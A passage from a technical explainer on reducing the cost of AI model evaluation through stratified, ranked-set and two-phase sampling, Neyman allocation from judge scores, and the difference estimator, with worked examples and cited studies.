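An evaluator can increase the share of variance that strata could remove by running the model several times on each item and using the average as the outcome. With ten runs per item and evenly spread probabilities, the coin-toss noise falls from 1/6 to 1/60 and the total variance from 1/4 to 1/10, so strata could remove up to five-sixths of the variance. But the estimate is not necessarily more accurate for the same total number of runs. With perfect forecasts and fine strata, ten runs on each of 100 items give the same variance as one run on each of 1,000. Repeated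 runs are worthwhile if preparing or grading an item costs much more than running it.

When most responses pass, an automatic judge can agree with human graders often and still correlate weakly with them. Suppose the judge and the human graders each pass 90% of responses and agree on 86% of them. If each had passed 90% independently at random, they would agree on 82%. The correlation is only 0.22, so stratifying on the judge's verdicts would remove about 5% of the variance. A judge that reports a probability instead of a pass/fail verdict is usually a better proxy, because the probability can also distinguish between the responses the judge passes.

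### Order and calibration

Proportional allocation uses the proxy only to group items, so a miscalibrated proxy works as well as a calibrated one if it puts the items in the right order and the evaluator forms quantile bins. For example, a model might report confidences of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99 on groups of questions where its true success rates are 30%, 60% and 90%. Sorting by these confidences gives the same strata as sorting by the true rates. Overconfident scores can do harm when they also determine how many labels each stratum receives.

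Other rules for placing the cuts depend on the scale of the scores. K-means uses the distances between scores, so a distorted scale moves its boundaries. Fogliato and colleagues tested how much this matters by recalibrating their larger model's scores on a separate half of each dataset and repeating the k-means stratification. The ratio of the stratified estimate's MSE to that of simple random sampling fell from 0.60 to 0.54 on Caltech 101, stayed at 0.51 on ImageNet-1K and rose from 0.35 to 0.42 on Oxford-IIIT Pet. They concluded that calibration made no real difference under proportional allocation.

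The ordinary correlation coefficient also depends on how the proxy is scaled, so it can understate what stratification will achieve. Suppose the outcome spreads evenly from 0 to 1 and the proxy is its tenth power. The proxy orders the items perfectly, but the correlation is only 0.66. For five strata, the formula would put the remaining variance at 58%, but quantile bins would leave only 4%. The understatement can be even greater when the relation changes direction. If the proxy spreads evenly from −1 to 1 and the outcome is its square, the correlation is zero, yet five equal strata remove about 81% of the variance. A model that fails on both very short and very long documents would produce this kind of pattern.

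An evaluator with past outcomes can avoid these problems by sorting the old items into the planned strata and calculating the share of the outcome variance that lies between strata. This share is the expected gain, and the calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the relation between proxy score and outcome. It does need a reasonable number of past outcomes, because chance differences between the stratum averages inflate the share when each stratum has few items.

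Miscalibration makes stratification less effective when it varies between kinds of item. If a judge scores Spanish responses 0.2 lower than equally good English ones, sorting the whole pool by score puts good Spanish responses in the same strata as mediocre English ones. The estimate stays unbiased, but the strata are less uniform. Sorting each language separately avoids this mixing, if there are enough labels for the additional strata.

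### Ranked set sampling

Since order is enough, an evaluator doesn't need numerical scores. In 1952, while working on pasture yields, G. A. McIntyre proposed a method now known as *ranked set sampling*. According to Wolfe, McIntyre wanted better estimates of average crop yields without a large increase in the number of fields needing expensive, tedious measurement. A person can often see which of three plots has the most grass before anyone cuts and weighs it.

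To use sets of three, the evaluator draws nine specimens at random and divides them at random into three sets. Someone ranks the specimens within each set by eye or with a cheap measurement. The evaluator then measures the lowest-ranked specimen of the first set, the middle one of the second and the highest of the third, and repeats the process until there are enough measurements. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Ranked Set Sampling* (1995) gives the example of a researcher measuring students' heights. The researcher invites three students to breakfast and measures the one who looks shortest, then measures the middle one of three others at lunch and the tallest of another three at dinner. These three heights tend to be more evenly spaced than those of three students chosen at random.

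The average of the measured outcomes is unbiased even if the ranking is poor, as long as the evaluator measures every rank equally often and the ranking does not depend on which rank is due for measurement. Each specimen in a set receives exactly one rank, so the mean outcomes of the specimens ranked first, second and third average to the population mean.

The variance formula resembles the one for stratification. Let k be the set size and μ_r the average outcome of specimens with true rank r. With perfect ranking and n measurements in total,

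Var = (1/n) · [ σ² − (1/k) Σ (μ_r − θ)² ]

Differences between ranks do not add to the error, just as differences between strata do not. The *efficiency under perfect ranking*, E, is the variance of a simple random sample divided by that of a perfectly ranked set sample. *On Some Recent Developments in Ranked Set Sampling* (Sinha, 2005) reports that E lies between 1 and (k + 1)/2, reaching the upper limit when outcomes are uniformly distributed. For normally distributed outcomes and sets of three, E is about 1.91.

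When the ranking uses a proxy with correlation ρ, and the outcome depends linearly on that proxy, only the predictable part benefits:

Var = (σ²/n) · [ (1 − ρ²) + ρ²/E ]

This is the stratification formula with 1/H² replaced by 1/E, where E now refers to the proxy's distribution. With sets of three, ρ = 0.7 and a normal proxy, the bracket is 0.51 + 0.49/1.91, so about 77% of the variance remains. If scores exist for the whole pool, three equal-sized strata leave only about 61%, because their score ranges don't overlap, whereas the lowest-ranked item in one set can score higher than the highest-ranked item in another. Ranked sets are more useful when nobody can score every item but someone can compare a few at a time. For example, an expert who can't grade 500 long reports might still be able to rank three of them after a quick look at each.

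The mathematical work on ranking errors goes back to T. R. Dell and J. L. Clutter. According to Mode, Conquest and Marker in *Ranked Set Sampling for Ecological Research*, they showed in 1972 that unbiased ranking errors leave the estimate unbiased, and that completely random ranking gives the same precision as simple random sampling. Ranking errors therefore reduce the gain in precision and can waste the effort of ranking, but they do not make the estimate worse than one from the same number of random measurements. Dell and Clutter modelled an observer who perceives each specimen's true value plus a random error and ranks the perceived values. If the error has half the variance of the outcomes, the correlation between perceived and true values is 0.82. For normal outcomes, sets of three then give an estimate with about 68% of the variance it would have under simple random sampling. Real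 observers may not fit this model, since they could recognise extremes reliably but confuse middling specimens.

Field trials have given moderate gains. In experiments by Cobby and colleagues on grass and clover, which the EPA guide summarises, several observers ranked sets of three small plots. For clover content in the most favourable experiment, the efficiency was 1.36 for the worst observer and 1.62 for the best, against 1.72 for perfect ranking. The standard errors were nearly 0.2, so the difference between the observers is uncertain. Where the three plots in a set lay close together, even perfect ranking of grass gave an efficiency of only 1.31, because neighbouring plots were too similar. Drawing the plots from the entire field raised this to 1.66. An evaluator would likewise gain less from ranking sets of near-duplicate questions.

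Larger sets raise E, but they are harder to rank and require more specimens per measurement, so practitioners usually choose sets of three or four. In a University of Kent study of deposits on leaves, the efficiency was about 1.5 after the researchers allowed for ranking errors and the effort of collecting and ranking the extra leaves.

Mode and colleagues worked out when ranking is worth its cost. Sets of three require three rankings per measurement. If outcomes are normally distributed and the ranking is perfect, the method breaks even when measuring a specimen costs about three times as much as ranking one. Their formula for this ratio is k / (E − 1), where k is the set size and E is the efficiency actually achieved. At ρ = 0.7, E is about 1.31, and the break-even ratio rises to nearly ten.

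### When the proxy costs money

Scores can be expensive too, particularly if they require a capable judge or a laboratory test. In *two-phase sampling*, whose theory Neyman published in 1938, the evaluator scores a large random sample of items and then labels only part of it. Ahmed and Bonham's *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation* applies this approach to vegetation, where estimating plant mass indirectly is cheaper than measuring it directly.

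Let N now stand for the number of items scored, drawn from a much larger supply, and n for the number labelled. If the evaluator labelled all N, the variance would be σ²/N. Labelling only n of them adds further uncertainty, but only about the part of the outcome that the scores cannot predict. With enough strata, the total is approximately

Var = σ²/N + σ²(1 − ρ²)(1/n − 1/N) = σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + σ²ρ²/N

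The sample-size formula in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* rearranges to the same expression. When ρ² = 0.7, an evaluator needs about 65 human reviews to match the precision of 200 if the judge scores 2,000 responses. However many responses the judge scores, the number of reviews needed never falls below the original number times 1 − ρ², which is 60 in this case. When ρ² = 0.1, matching the precision of 100 reviews takes 95 reviews if the judge scores 200 responses and 92 if it scores 400.

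Suppose a score costs c₁ and a label costs c₂, with a total budget C = c₁N + c₂n. The variance is lowest when

N/n = [ρ / √(1 − ρ²)] · √(c₂/c₁)

and the lowest variance is

σ² · [ √((1 − ρ²)·c₂) + ρ·√c₁ ]² / C

Spending the whole budget on labels for a simple random sample gives σ²c₂/C. Two-phase sampling has the smaller variance if √(1 − ρ²)·√c₂ + ρ√c₁ is less than √c₂, which rearranges to

c₂/c₁ > (1 + √(1 − ρ²))² / ρ²

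For stratified two-phase sampling to beat simple random sampling, a label must cost about 42 times as much as a proxy score at ρ = 0.3, 14 times at ρ = 0.5, 6 times at ρ = 0.7 and 2.5 times at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0, no cost ratio is high enough, which agrees with Kono, who lists zero correlation among the cases where the method has no advantage.

If the evaluator knows the costs, the same inequality gives the lowest useful correlation, 2√r / (1 + r), where r = c₂/c₁. Mode and colleagues collected cost ratios for pairs of expensive and cheap field methods, and the minimum correlation varies considerably across these pairs.

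| Measurement | Cost of expensive method relative to cheap one | Correlation needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil in sediment | 5.3 | 0.73 |
| Fish abundance | 20 | 0.43 |
| Radiation | 50 | 0.28 |

The gain is tiny just above the threshold. At ρ = 0.7, the variance is 76% of the simple-random variance when a label costs 20 times as much as a score, and 61% when it costs 100 times as much. It would be 51% if scores were free. With a $2,000 budget, if human labels cost $20 each and judge scores cost 20 cents each, the best design at ρ = 0.7 scores about 890 responses and labels 91 of them, instead of labelling 100 and scoring none.

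The derivation assumes that every score costs the same and every label costs the same. Cochran uses a similar cost function for stratified surveys and considers it appropriate when measurement is the main expense, but costs such as travel between sites follow a different pattern. The threshold also depends on a linear relation and a known correlation. If the scores already exist for another purpose, their cost no longer matters and any positive correlation is worth using.

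Evaluators often want the average over a fixed pool, so they must score every item or stratify on something else. Scoring the whole pool uses c₁N of the budget, which leaves less for labels. When the labelled share of the pool is small, stratifying by the scores improves the estimate only if scoring costs less than ρ² of the total budget. For a pool of 1,000 responses and a budget of $2,000, a judge with ρ = 0.5 must cost less than about 50 cents a response.

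### Whether an old correlation holds for a new model

These calculations need a value of ρ before the labels exist. That value usually comes from earlier models and may not apply to the next one. On the question-answering dataset AttributedQA, Liu and colleagues used the same automatic checker as the proxy for every system. By the formula, the checker's gains correspond to a correlation of about 0.57 for one system and 0.8 for another, so a value measured on one could have been badly wrong for the other.

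The correlation depends on the outcome being measured as much as on the system. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* cites a study by Kumar and colleagues that compared language models with experts on 21 aspects of empathic communication. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. An evaluator estimating several such qualities from one sample needs a separate correlation for each.

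Difficulty scores from earlier models have a weakness when the new model is much stronger. The invented example below sorts questions into five equal strata by how often older models answered them correctly.

| Stratum | Success rate of an older model | Success rate of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 90% | 99% |
| Second | 70% | 98% |
| Third | 50% | 95% |
| Fourth | 30% | 90% |
| Hardest | 10% | 78% |
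| Whole pool | 50% | 92% |
| Variance removed by stratification | 32% | 8% |

The strata are still in the correct order of difficulty for the stronger model, but the share of the variance they remove is only a quarter as large. The easier strata are almost indistinguishable, and even in the hardest one the old scores do little to predict which questions the stronger model will miss. The estimate is still more accurate than it was for the older model, because success rates near 100% produce less noise. With 100 labels, the standard error is 4.1 points for the older model and 2.6 for the stronger one. However, an evaluator who had expected stratification to save 32% of the labels would save less than that.

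Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite pattern with proxies that they rebuilt for each model. Gains were consistently larger for ConvNeXT image classifiers than for the far less accurate ResNet classifiers, with a larger model of the same family as the surrogate in each case. Gains also tended to be larger after they trained an additional layer on top of a classifier to improve its accuracy. A better classifier can have more informative confidence scores, whereas old difficulty ratings do not improve with the model. This is a reason to prefer scores based on the new model's own responses, such as its confidence or a judge's assessment, over difficulty ratings alone.

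The items may also change while the model stays the same. In tests by Fogliato and colleagues on images from new sources, stratification usually helped less. Benchmark designers often remove questions that current models already answer correctly, which narrows the range of difficulty. If ρ = 0.7 over an evenly spread pool and the designers keep only the harder half, the variance explained by the linear fit falls by three-quarters, the error variance stays the same, and the correlation drops to 0.44. Pooling results from several systems can instead overstate the correlation. A judge may rank systems almost perfectly by their average quality and still be poor at predicting which of one system's responses a human will reject. Only the correlation among a single system's responses matters for estimating that system's score.

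Even without any such change, a small set of past labels gives an imprecise estimate of the correlation. With 50 labels and a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval for normally distributed data is about 0.26 to 0.68, so the removable share of the variance could be anywhere from 7% to 47%.

Overestimating the correlation leads to a sample that is too small. Suppose an evaluator assumes ρ = 0.7, uses five strata and takes 53 labels to match the precision of a simple random sample of 100. If the true correlation is 0.5, those labels only match a simple random sample of about 70, and the standard error is 20% larger than planned. It would be safer to choose the sample size using the lowest correlation seen on recent models, or to assume no gain from stratification when the new model differs greatly from them.

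## How many measurements each group receives

Proportional allocation gives the hard fifth of the running example 20 of the 100 labels, although those questions account for 57% of the remaining variance. Moving some labels from easy questions to hard ones makes the estimate more accurate, up to a point. The best division depends on how much outcomes vary within each stratum, which the evaluator doesn't know before labelling. Evaluators who guessed this variation from proxy scores have sometimes halved their error and sometimes increased it by more than half.

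### Neyman allocation

For any fixed set of quotas n_h, the variance of the stratified mean is

Var(θ̂) = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h − Σ W_h S_h² / N

Only the left-hand sum depends on the quotas. One more label in stratum h lowers it by W_h²S_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)], which is close to (W_hS_h/n_h)². As long as this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the evaluator can gain by moving a label to where it is larger. At the best division no move helps, so W_hS_h/n_h must be the same in every stratum. Hence

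n_h = n · W_hS_h / (W₁S₁ + … + W_HS_H)

The rule is usually named after Neyman, who derived it in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), though Alexander Tschuprow had published an equivalent result in 1923. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, the statistician Arthur Bowley had thought it essential that every unit have the same chance of selection, and Neyman reached the rule by relaxing that condition.

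The formula rarely gives whole numbers. To find the best whole-number quotas, the evaluator can start with the minimum in each stratum and assign the remaining labels one at a time, each to the stratum where it lowers the variance most.

In the running example, the standard deviation is √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.218 among easy questions and 0.5 among hard ones. Multiplying these by the groups' shares, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.174 and 0.100, so Neyman allocation assigns 64 labels to easy questions and 36 to hard ones. The standard error falls from 3.0 points to 2.7, and the smallest reliably detectable difference from a fixed requirement falls from 8.3 points to 7.7.

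Substituting the optimal quotas into the variance shows where the improvement comes from. Write S̄ for the weighted average of the stratum standard deviations. Then

Var(proportional) − Var(Neyman) = (1/n) · Σ W_h (S_h − S̄)²

Proportional allocation reduces variance when the stratum averages differ, and Neyman allocation reduces it further when the stratum standard deviations differ. Neither reduction can be negative, so Fogliato and colleagues conclude that when the strata are large and the evaluator knows every S_h, Neyman allocation has the lowest variance, followed by proportional allocation and then simple random sampling.

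For pass/fail outcomes, the extra gain over proportional allocation is often small. The standard deviation is 0.50 at a success rate of 50%, 0.46 at 30% or 70%, and 0.40 at 20% or 80%. Two strata with success rates of 30% and 70% have the same standard deviation, so they should get labels in proportion to their sizes. Departing from proportional allocation becomes useful when some strata have success rates near 0% or 100%. *Chapter 3 Stratification*, a survey-methods textbook chapter, also describes the typical gain as small.

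According to the same chapter, an optimal allocation is optimal for only one outcome. Suppose the evaluator also grades the 100 responses for politeness, and politeness varies equally in both strata. The variance of the overall politeness score is 11% higher with quotas of 64 and 36 than with proportional quotas. An evaluator who reports several qualities from one sample therefore has a good reason to stay close to proportional allocation.

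### When labels differ in cost

If a label in stratum h costs c_h, the evaluator should compare the reduction in variance per dollar. Setting (W_hS_h/n_h)²/c_h equal across strata gives

n_h ∝ W_hS_h / √c_h

SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a program that draws survey samples, gives this rule. The rule divides by the square root of the cost per label, so a stratum whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many as it otherwise would.

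Costs can cancel the advantage of sampling hard items more heavily. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra's runs cost $101 on average for each solved task and $664 for each unsolved one. At those prices, a task costs about $129 on average in a stratum with 95% success and about $383 in one with 50% success. A proportional sample of 100 tasks from the running example would cost about $18,000 and have a standard error of 2.97 points. If the evaluator used Neyman allocation and ignored cost, the same money would pay for only about 81 tasks, and the error would be slightly larger, at 3.04 points. Under the cost-weighted rule, it would pay for about 70 easy tasks and 23 hard ones, and the error would be 2.94 points.

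### Guessing the standard deviations from scores

All of these rules require S_h, which must be guessed because the outcomes haven't been measured yet. For pass/fail outcomes, the usual guess treats the proxy score as a probability and gives √(s̄_h(1 − s̄_h)), where s̄_h is the average score in the stratum.

Suppose the average score of the hard questions correctly equals 0.5, while the average for the easy questions, whose true success rate is 95%, takes various values. With 100 labels, the quotas and the resulting standard errors are:

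| Average score of the easy questions | Easy labels | Hard labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 71 | 29 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 (correct) | 64 | 36 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 44 | 56 | 2.9 |
| 0.995 | 36 | 64 | 3.2 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 80 | 4.1 |

Scoring the easy questions at 0.90, five points too low, has almost no effect on the standard error, but scoring them at 0.999, about five points too high, raises it to 4.1 points. The standard error is 3.0 under proportional allocation and 3.5 for a simple random sample that ignores the scores. The score of 0.999 implies a standard deviation of 0.03 when the true value is 0.22, so the easy questions get a fifth of the labels even though they make up four-fifths of the pool. Each easy question in the sample then represents 4% of the pool, and one unexpected failure among them lowers the estimate by four points.

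The evaluator may not notice, because with a 5% failure rate, 20 easy questions contain no failures about 36% of the time. The usual formula would then give a standard error of about 1.1 points, because the easy stratum would appear to have no variation.

Liu and colleagues guessed the variance of outcomes in each stratum by adding the average uncertainty about individual items to the variance of the items' scores around the stratum average. For pass/fail outcomes, the sum simplifies to s̄_h(1 − s̄_h), but other outcomes need adjustments. For comparisons that can end in a tie, they subtracted a quarter of the average predicted tie probability, because a certain tie and an even chance of winning or losing both have a score of 0.5, but the outcome varies only in the second case. In AlpacaFarm, where most outcomes are averages of four people's votes, they divided the uncertainty about each item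 by the number of votes.

glide-py's *Samplers*, the documentation for a software library that combines human and automatic labels, uses a different guess, the standard deviation of the proxy labels within the stratum. This is reasonable for the natural groups it is meant for, such as languages or topics. It would be a mistake for strata defined by ranges of the proxy score, because scores in a narrow band around 0.5 barely vary, while the outcomes there are as variable as pass/fail outcomes can be.

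### Score-based quotas on human grades

Liu and colleagues tested the guess on their fully graded datasets. They varied the quotas and kept the ten strata, the budget and the stratified mean fixed. On AttributedQA, score-based quotas lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 systems relative to proportional quotas. The change in MSE ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase, with a median reduction of just under 5%.

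The largest improvement was for RTR-2, whose five lowest-scoring strata had no variation in outcomes. Because these strata had low scores, the allocation moved most of their labels to strata where outcomes varied.

The 71.7% increase was for a system called Post + reranking. Scores in its highest-scoring stratum were close to 1, so the guessed standard deviation was tiny and the quota fell from 25 labels to five. But people judged only 77% of the stratum's 100 answers to be supported by their evidence, and the true standard deviation was 0.42. Allowing for the labelled fraction, the stratum's contribution to the variance is proportional to 1/n_h − 1/100, where n_h is the number of labels it receives. That quantity rose more than sixfold, from 0.03 to 0.19.

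The second-largest increase, 51%, was for the other system with reranking in its name. Ignoring the scores would have raised that system's MSE by 48%, so the quotas more than cancelled the benefit of stratifying. A plausible reason is that reranking favours passages that look supportive, which could raise automatic scores more than human ones. If so, evaluators should be especially suspicious of high scores when a system has been optimised for something similar to the proxy.

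Preference data gave smaller effects in both directions. The score-based quotas cut the MSE on HelpSteer3 by 3% with the Mistral judge and by 7% with the Qwen judge. On AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, the results ranged from a 0.4% reduction to a 3.9% increase. Liu and colleagues also used the complete human grades to find the best possible quotas. These would have reduced the MSE by only 1% to 3.3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, so better scores could not have helped much there. On HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, the best quotas would have reduced it by 11%, and the score-based quotas achieved nearly two-thirds of that. In that setting, labelling only 5% of the pool instead of 25% shrank the reduction from 7.1% to 2.6%. At 5%, most of the labels go to meeting the minimum of two in each of 40 strata, which leaves few to allocate by score.

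### The effect of overconfidence

These results suggest that overconfident scores cause the damage, and Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the confidence directly. They applied a *temperature* T, a setting that makes probabilities more or less extreme. For a pass/fail outcome, it replaces a probability p with

p^(1/T) / [ p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) ]

A temperature of 0.5 moves 0.8 to about 0.94, and a temperature of 2 moves it to about 0.67. The strata stayed the same, so only the quotas changed.

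Sharper scores raised the MSE in 26 of the 27 combinations of data and judge. Softer scores lowered it in 20 and moved the quotas closer to proportional in 25. The combinations share data, so these results are not independent, but the direction is clear. In the running example, softening a score of 0.999 with T = 2 gives 0.97. The easy stratum then gets 58 labels instead of 20, and the standard error falls from 4.1 points to 2.8. Sharpening with T = 0.5 would leave a single label for 80% of the pool.

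In one preference comparison, softening the scores lowered the MSE even though they then matched human outcomes less well on average. Less extreme quotas can help on their own, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of better calibration.

Fogliato and colleagues had seen the same problem with image classifiers, where Neyman allocation from uncalibrated scores sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. On Pascal VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs, it gave too few labels to the stratum with scores near 1, where outcomes still varied considerably. It worked well on Stanford Cars, because the classifier made few errors on high-scoring images and proportional allocation gave those images more labels than they needed. On DMLab Frames, the strata had similar standard deviations, so Neyman and proportional allocation set nearly the same quotas.

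The failures disappeared when the researchers took scores from the larger surrogate model and recalibrated them against known outcomes. Neyman allocation then consistently matched or beat simple random sampling. But they fitted the calibration on all the labels in a random half of each dataset and did not count those labels toward the budget of 100. An evaluator who already had that many labels from the same pool would have little need to sample. In practice the calibration has to come from older data, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that Neyman allocation can have substantially higher variance than proportional allocation when the new data differ from the old.

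### A smoothed rule based on semantic entropy

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), Zeli Liu, Cong Liu and colleagues obtained more consistent gains with quotas that depend only weakly on the scores. Their proxy comes from a smaller surrogate model that answers every question ten times. They group the ten answers by meaning and calculate the *semantic entropy*, −Σ q log q, where q is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. A split of seven to three gives 0.61, and five different answers that each appear twice give 1.61. Unlike semantic entropy, entropy calculated from individual words would also rise when the model phrases one answer in several ways.

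They put all the questions with zero entropy in one stratum and divide the rest into four strata of equal size. To set the quotas, they calculate the *self-consistency* of each question, the share of the ten answers that fall in the largest group, and average it over the stratum to get p_h. The quotas are then

n_h ∝ W_h · [ √(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75 ]

The square root uses the surrogate's agreement with itself in place of the target model's success rate. This is a rough substitute, since a small model can give the same wrong answer ten times, and a better model can be right on items where the small one's answers vary. The added 0.75 limits the effect of such mismatches. The square root can never exceed 0.5, so the bracket lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and no stratum can have a sampling rate more than 1.67 times that of another.

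The team had tried giving each question its own selection probability and weighting the results to correct for it. Neither word-level nor semantic entropy beat simple random sampling with this method. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is difficult for the target model, the question has a small chance of selection and a very large weight if selected. Within a stratum, all labelled questions carry the same weight, which limits how much any one of them can distort the estimate.

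They tested the method on three text benchmarks and one that combines images with text, and calculated how many labels it needed to match a simple random sample.

| Benchmark | Pool size | Surrogate and target | Random labels | Labels with the smoothed rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 3,000 | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 12,032 | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
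| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images and text) | 4,329 | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

On MMLU-Redux, the surrogate generated 30,000 answers to save the evaluator 56 labels. That is worthwhile if each label takes an expert half an hour, but not if the aim is to reduce runs of a target model only about twice the surrogate's size. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can extract and check. The researchers did not test the method on open-ended responses, where grouping answers by meaning is harder and graders disagree.

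Further tests separated the effect of the strata from that of the quotas. The researchers used MMLU-Redux with a 2B surrogate and a 9B target, kept the same five strata, and averaged the MSE over budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

| Quotas | MSE relative to simple random sampling |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers in every stratum | 90.9% |
| Proportional to stratum size | 91.4% |
| Proportional to the square root of stratum size | 86.3% |
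| Smoothed rule | 83.7% |
| Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

The smoothed rule came within a point of true Neyman allocation on average, but the simulations can't measure a difference that small. At 100 labels, the smoothed rule scored 80.7%, better than the 85.7% for true Neyman allocation, although no other quotas should beat the true optimum except through small effects of rounding. With 3,000 simulated samples per budget, chance can move each figure by about three points. The advantage over proportional allocation averaged nearly eight points, which is too large to attribute to chance. The square-root rule, which uses no information about variance, probably helped by moving labels away from a large stratum of easy questions. It would do harm in a pool where the largest stratum was the most variable.

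The other settings mattered less. Five strata gave 83.7%, compared with 88.5% for two, 85.8% for three and 85.5% for eight. K-means and quantile cuts gave results within about a point of those from the separate zero-entropy stratum. Added constants of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gave between 83.7% and 84.0%, while a constant of 5 gave 87.6%. The researchers did not try a constant of zero, so their results do not show how the rule would have done without an added constant.

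### Why unequal quotas matter more in some pools

In this study, proportional allocation removed less than 9% of the MSE, and better quotas removed nearly as much again. On AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, proportional allocation accounted for almost all of the gain. The relative gains depend on whether the strata differ more in their averages or in their standard deviations.

Strata differ far more in their averages than in their standard deviations when success rates are spread around 50%, but this reverses when nearly everything passes. Strata with failure rates of 1% and 4% differ by only 0.03 in their averages, but their standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.20. The earlier example of an older model that averages 50% success and a stronger one that averages 92% shows both patterns. For the older model, proportional allocation removes 32% of the variance, and Neyman allocation reduces the remainder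 by 4%. For the stronger model, the reductions are 8% and 19%.

MMLU-Redux is probably similar to the stronger model's case, since recent models answer most of its questions correctly. People's preferences between two chatbot responses are closer to the older model's case. AttributedQA has large differences of both kinds, and the best possible quotas there would have cut the MSE by 8% to 69%, depending on the system.

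Unequal quotas therefore have the most potential to help in pools where many strata have success rates near 100%. The guess is also most fragile in these pools, because the small difference between a 99.9% and a 95% success rate changes the standard deviation about sevenfold.

### Safeguards for score-based quotas

The variance changes little near its minimum, so an evaluator can get most of the improvement over proportional allocation without finding the exact optimum. In the running example, any number of hard questions from 21 to 56 gives a lower standard error than the proportional 20. The table applies several simple rules that use this flatness to the running example, once with the overconfident score of 0.999 for easy questions and once with the correct 0.95.

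| Rule | Easy and hard labels, score 0.999 | Standard error | Easy and hard labels, score 0.95 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 80, 20 | 3.0 | 80, 20 | 3.0 |
| Neyman from the raw score | 20, 80 | 4.1 | 64, 36 | 2.7 |
| At least half the proportional quota | 40, 60 | 3.0 | 64, 36 | 2.7 |
| Added constant of 0.75 | 71, 29 | 2.8 | 76, 24 | 2.9 |
| Average with proportional | 50, 50 | 2.8 | 72, 28 | 2.8 |
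| Score softened with T = 2 | 58, 42 | 2.8 | 76, 24 | 2.9 |

A minimum quota works only if it grows with the size of the stratum. Yang Liu and colleagues required at least two labels from each stratum, which had no effect on the stratum whose quota fell from 25 to five. A minimum of half the proportional quota would have given that stratum 12 or 13 labels. With such a minimum, the variance is at most about twice that of proportional allocation, however wrong the scores are.

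The added constant has a similar effect. With a constant of 0.75, every stratum receives at least 60% of its proportional quota, so the same stratum would have received 15 labels, and the variance can exceed the proportional variance by at most two-thirds. That limit is for the worst possible scores, and ordinary mistakes increase the variance much less. The constant also reduces the gain when the scores are right.

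Survey statisticians often average the Neyman and proportional quotas, usually with equal weights. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, an article on business surveys, studies every mixture of the two and proves that the criterion is nearly flat around the best one. Like the floor, the equal-weight average keeps at least half of each proportional quota, so it has the same twofold limit. In the running example, it does better than the floor with the overconfident score because it moves the quotas less.

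Some quotas exceed the number of items in their stratum. The evaluator should then label the whole stratum and divide the remaining budget among the other strata. The glide-py library caps the quota but does not redistribute the excess, so it can leave part of the budget unused. It also selects each item by a separate random draw, so the number of labels in a stratum matches its quota only on average. An evaluator who wants the full benefit of stratification should draw exactly n_h items from each stratum.

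If people have graded an earlier model's responses, the evaluator can replace the guess with the standard deviation of those grades in each planned stratum. It is important to check whether the score finds the strata where human outcomes vary, because a judge's overall accuracy does not show this. A short record without failures does not prove that the variance is zero. If 50 past responses in the top stratum all passed, the true failure rate could still be 6%, since at that rate all 50 would pass about 5% of the time. Calculating S_h from the 6% is safer, because overestimating S_h wastes a few labels, while underestimating it can leave most of the pool almost unmeasured.

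## Correcting the estimate with the same scores

An evaluator can also label a simple random sample and then use the proxy scores to adjust the result. A random sample may contain too many easy items, which the evaluator can detect by comparing the scores of the labelled items with those of the whole pool. This correction removes much the same error as stratification, so using both usually gains little over using one.

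### The difference estimator

Survey statisticians call the simplest correction the *difference estimator*. It takes three steps:

1. Average the proxy scores over the whole pool.
2. Label a random sample, and subtract each item's score from its outcome to get the proxy's error on that item.
3. Average these errors and add the result to the pool's average score.

In symbols, with s for the scores,

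θ̂ = s̄_pool + (ȳ − s̄_sample)

In the pool of 800 easy and 200 hard questions, suppose an automatic grader gives each easy question a score of 1.00 and each hard one 0.55. Both scores are five points above the true success rates, so the grader's average over the pool is 0.91, while the true average is 0.86. A random sample of 100 contains 84 easy questions and 16 hard ones, and the model gets 80 of the easy ones and 8 of the hard ones right, for a plain average of 0.88. The grader's average score on the same sample is 0.928, which overestimates the model's result by 0.928 − 0.88 = 0.048. Subtracting this from the grader's pool average gives a corrected estimate of 0.91 − 0.048 = 0.862.

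The correction removed the effect of the grader's leniency and adjusted for the four extra easy questions in the sample. Over repeated random samples, the grader's mean error on the labelled items averages out to its mean error over the pool, so the estimate is unbiased however lenient or harsh the grader is. The variance formula is the same as for a simple random sample, but with the grader's errors in place of the outcomes, so errors add variance only if they differ from item to item.

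Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a modern form of this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes the usual setting, with a small labelled sample and a larger unlabelled one drawn from the same distribution. For an average, PPI is the same as the older survey method, as the title of *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) states. PPI also extends to other quantities, such as regression coefficients.

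### A weight for poor proxies

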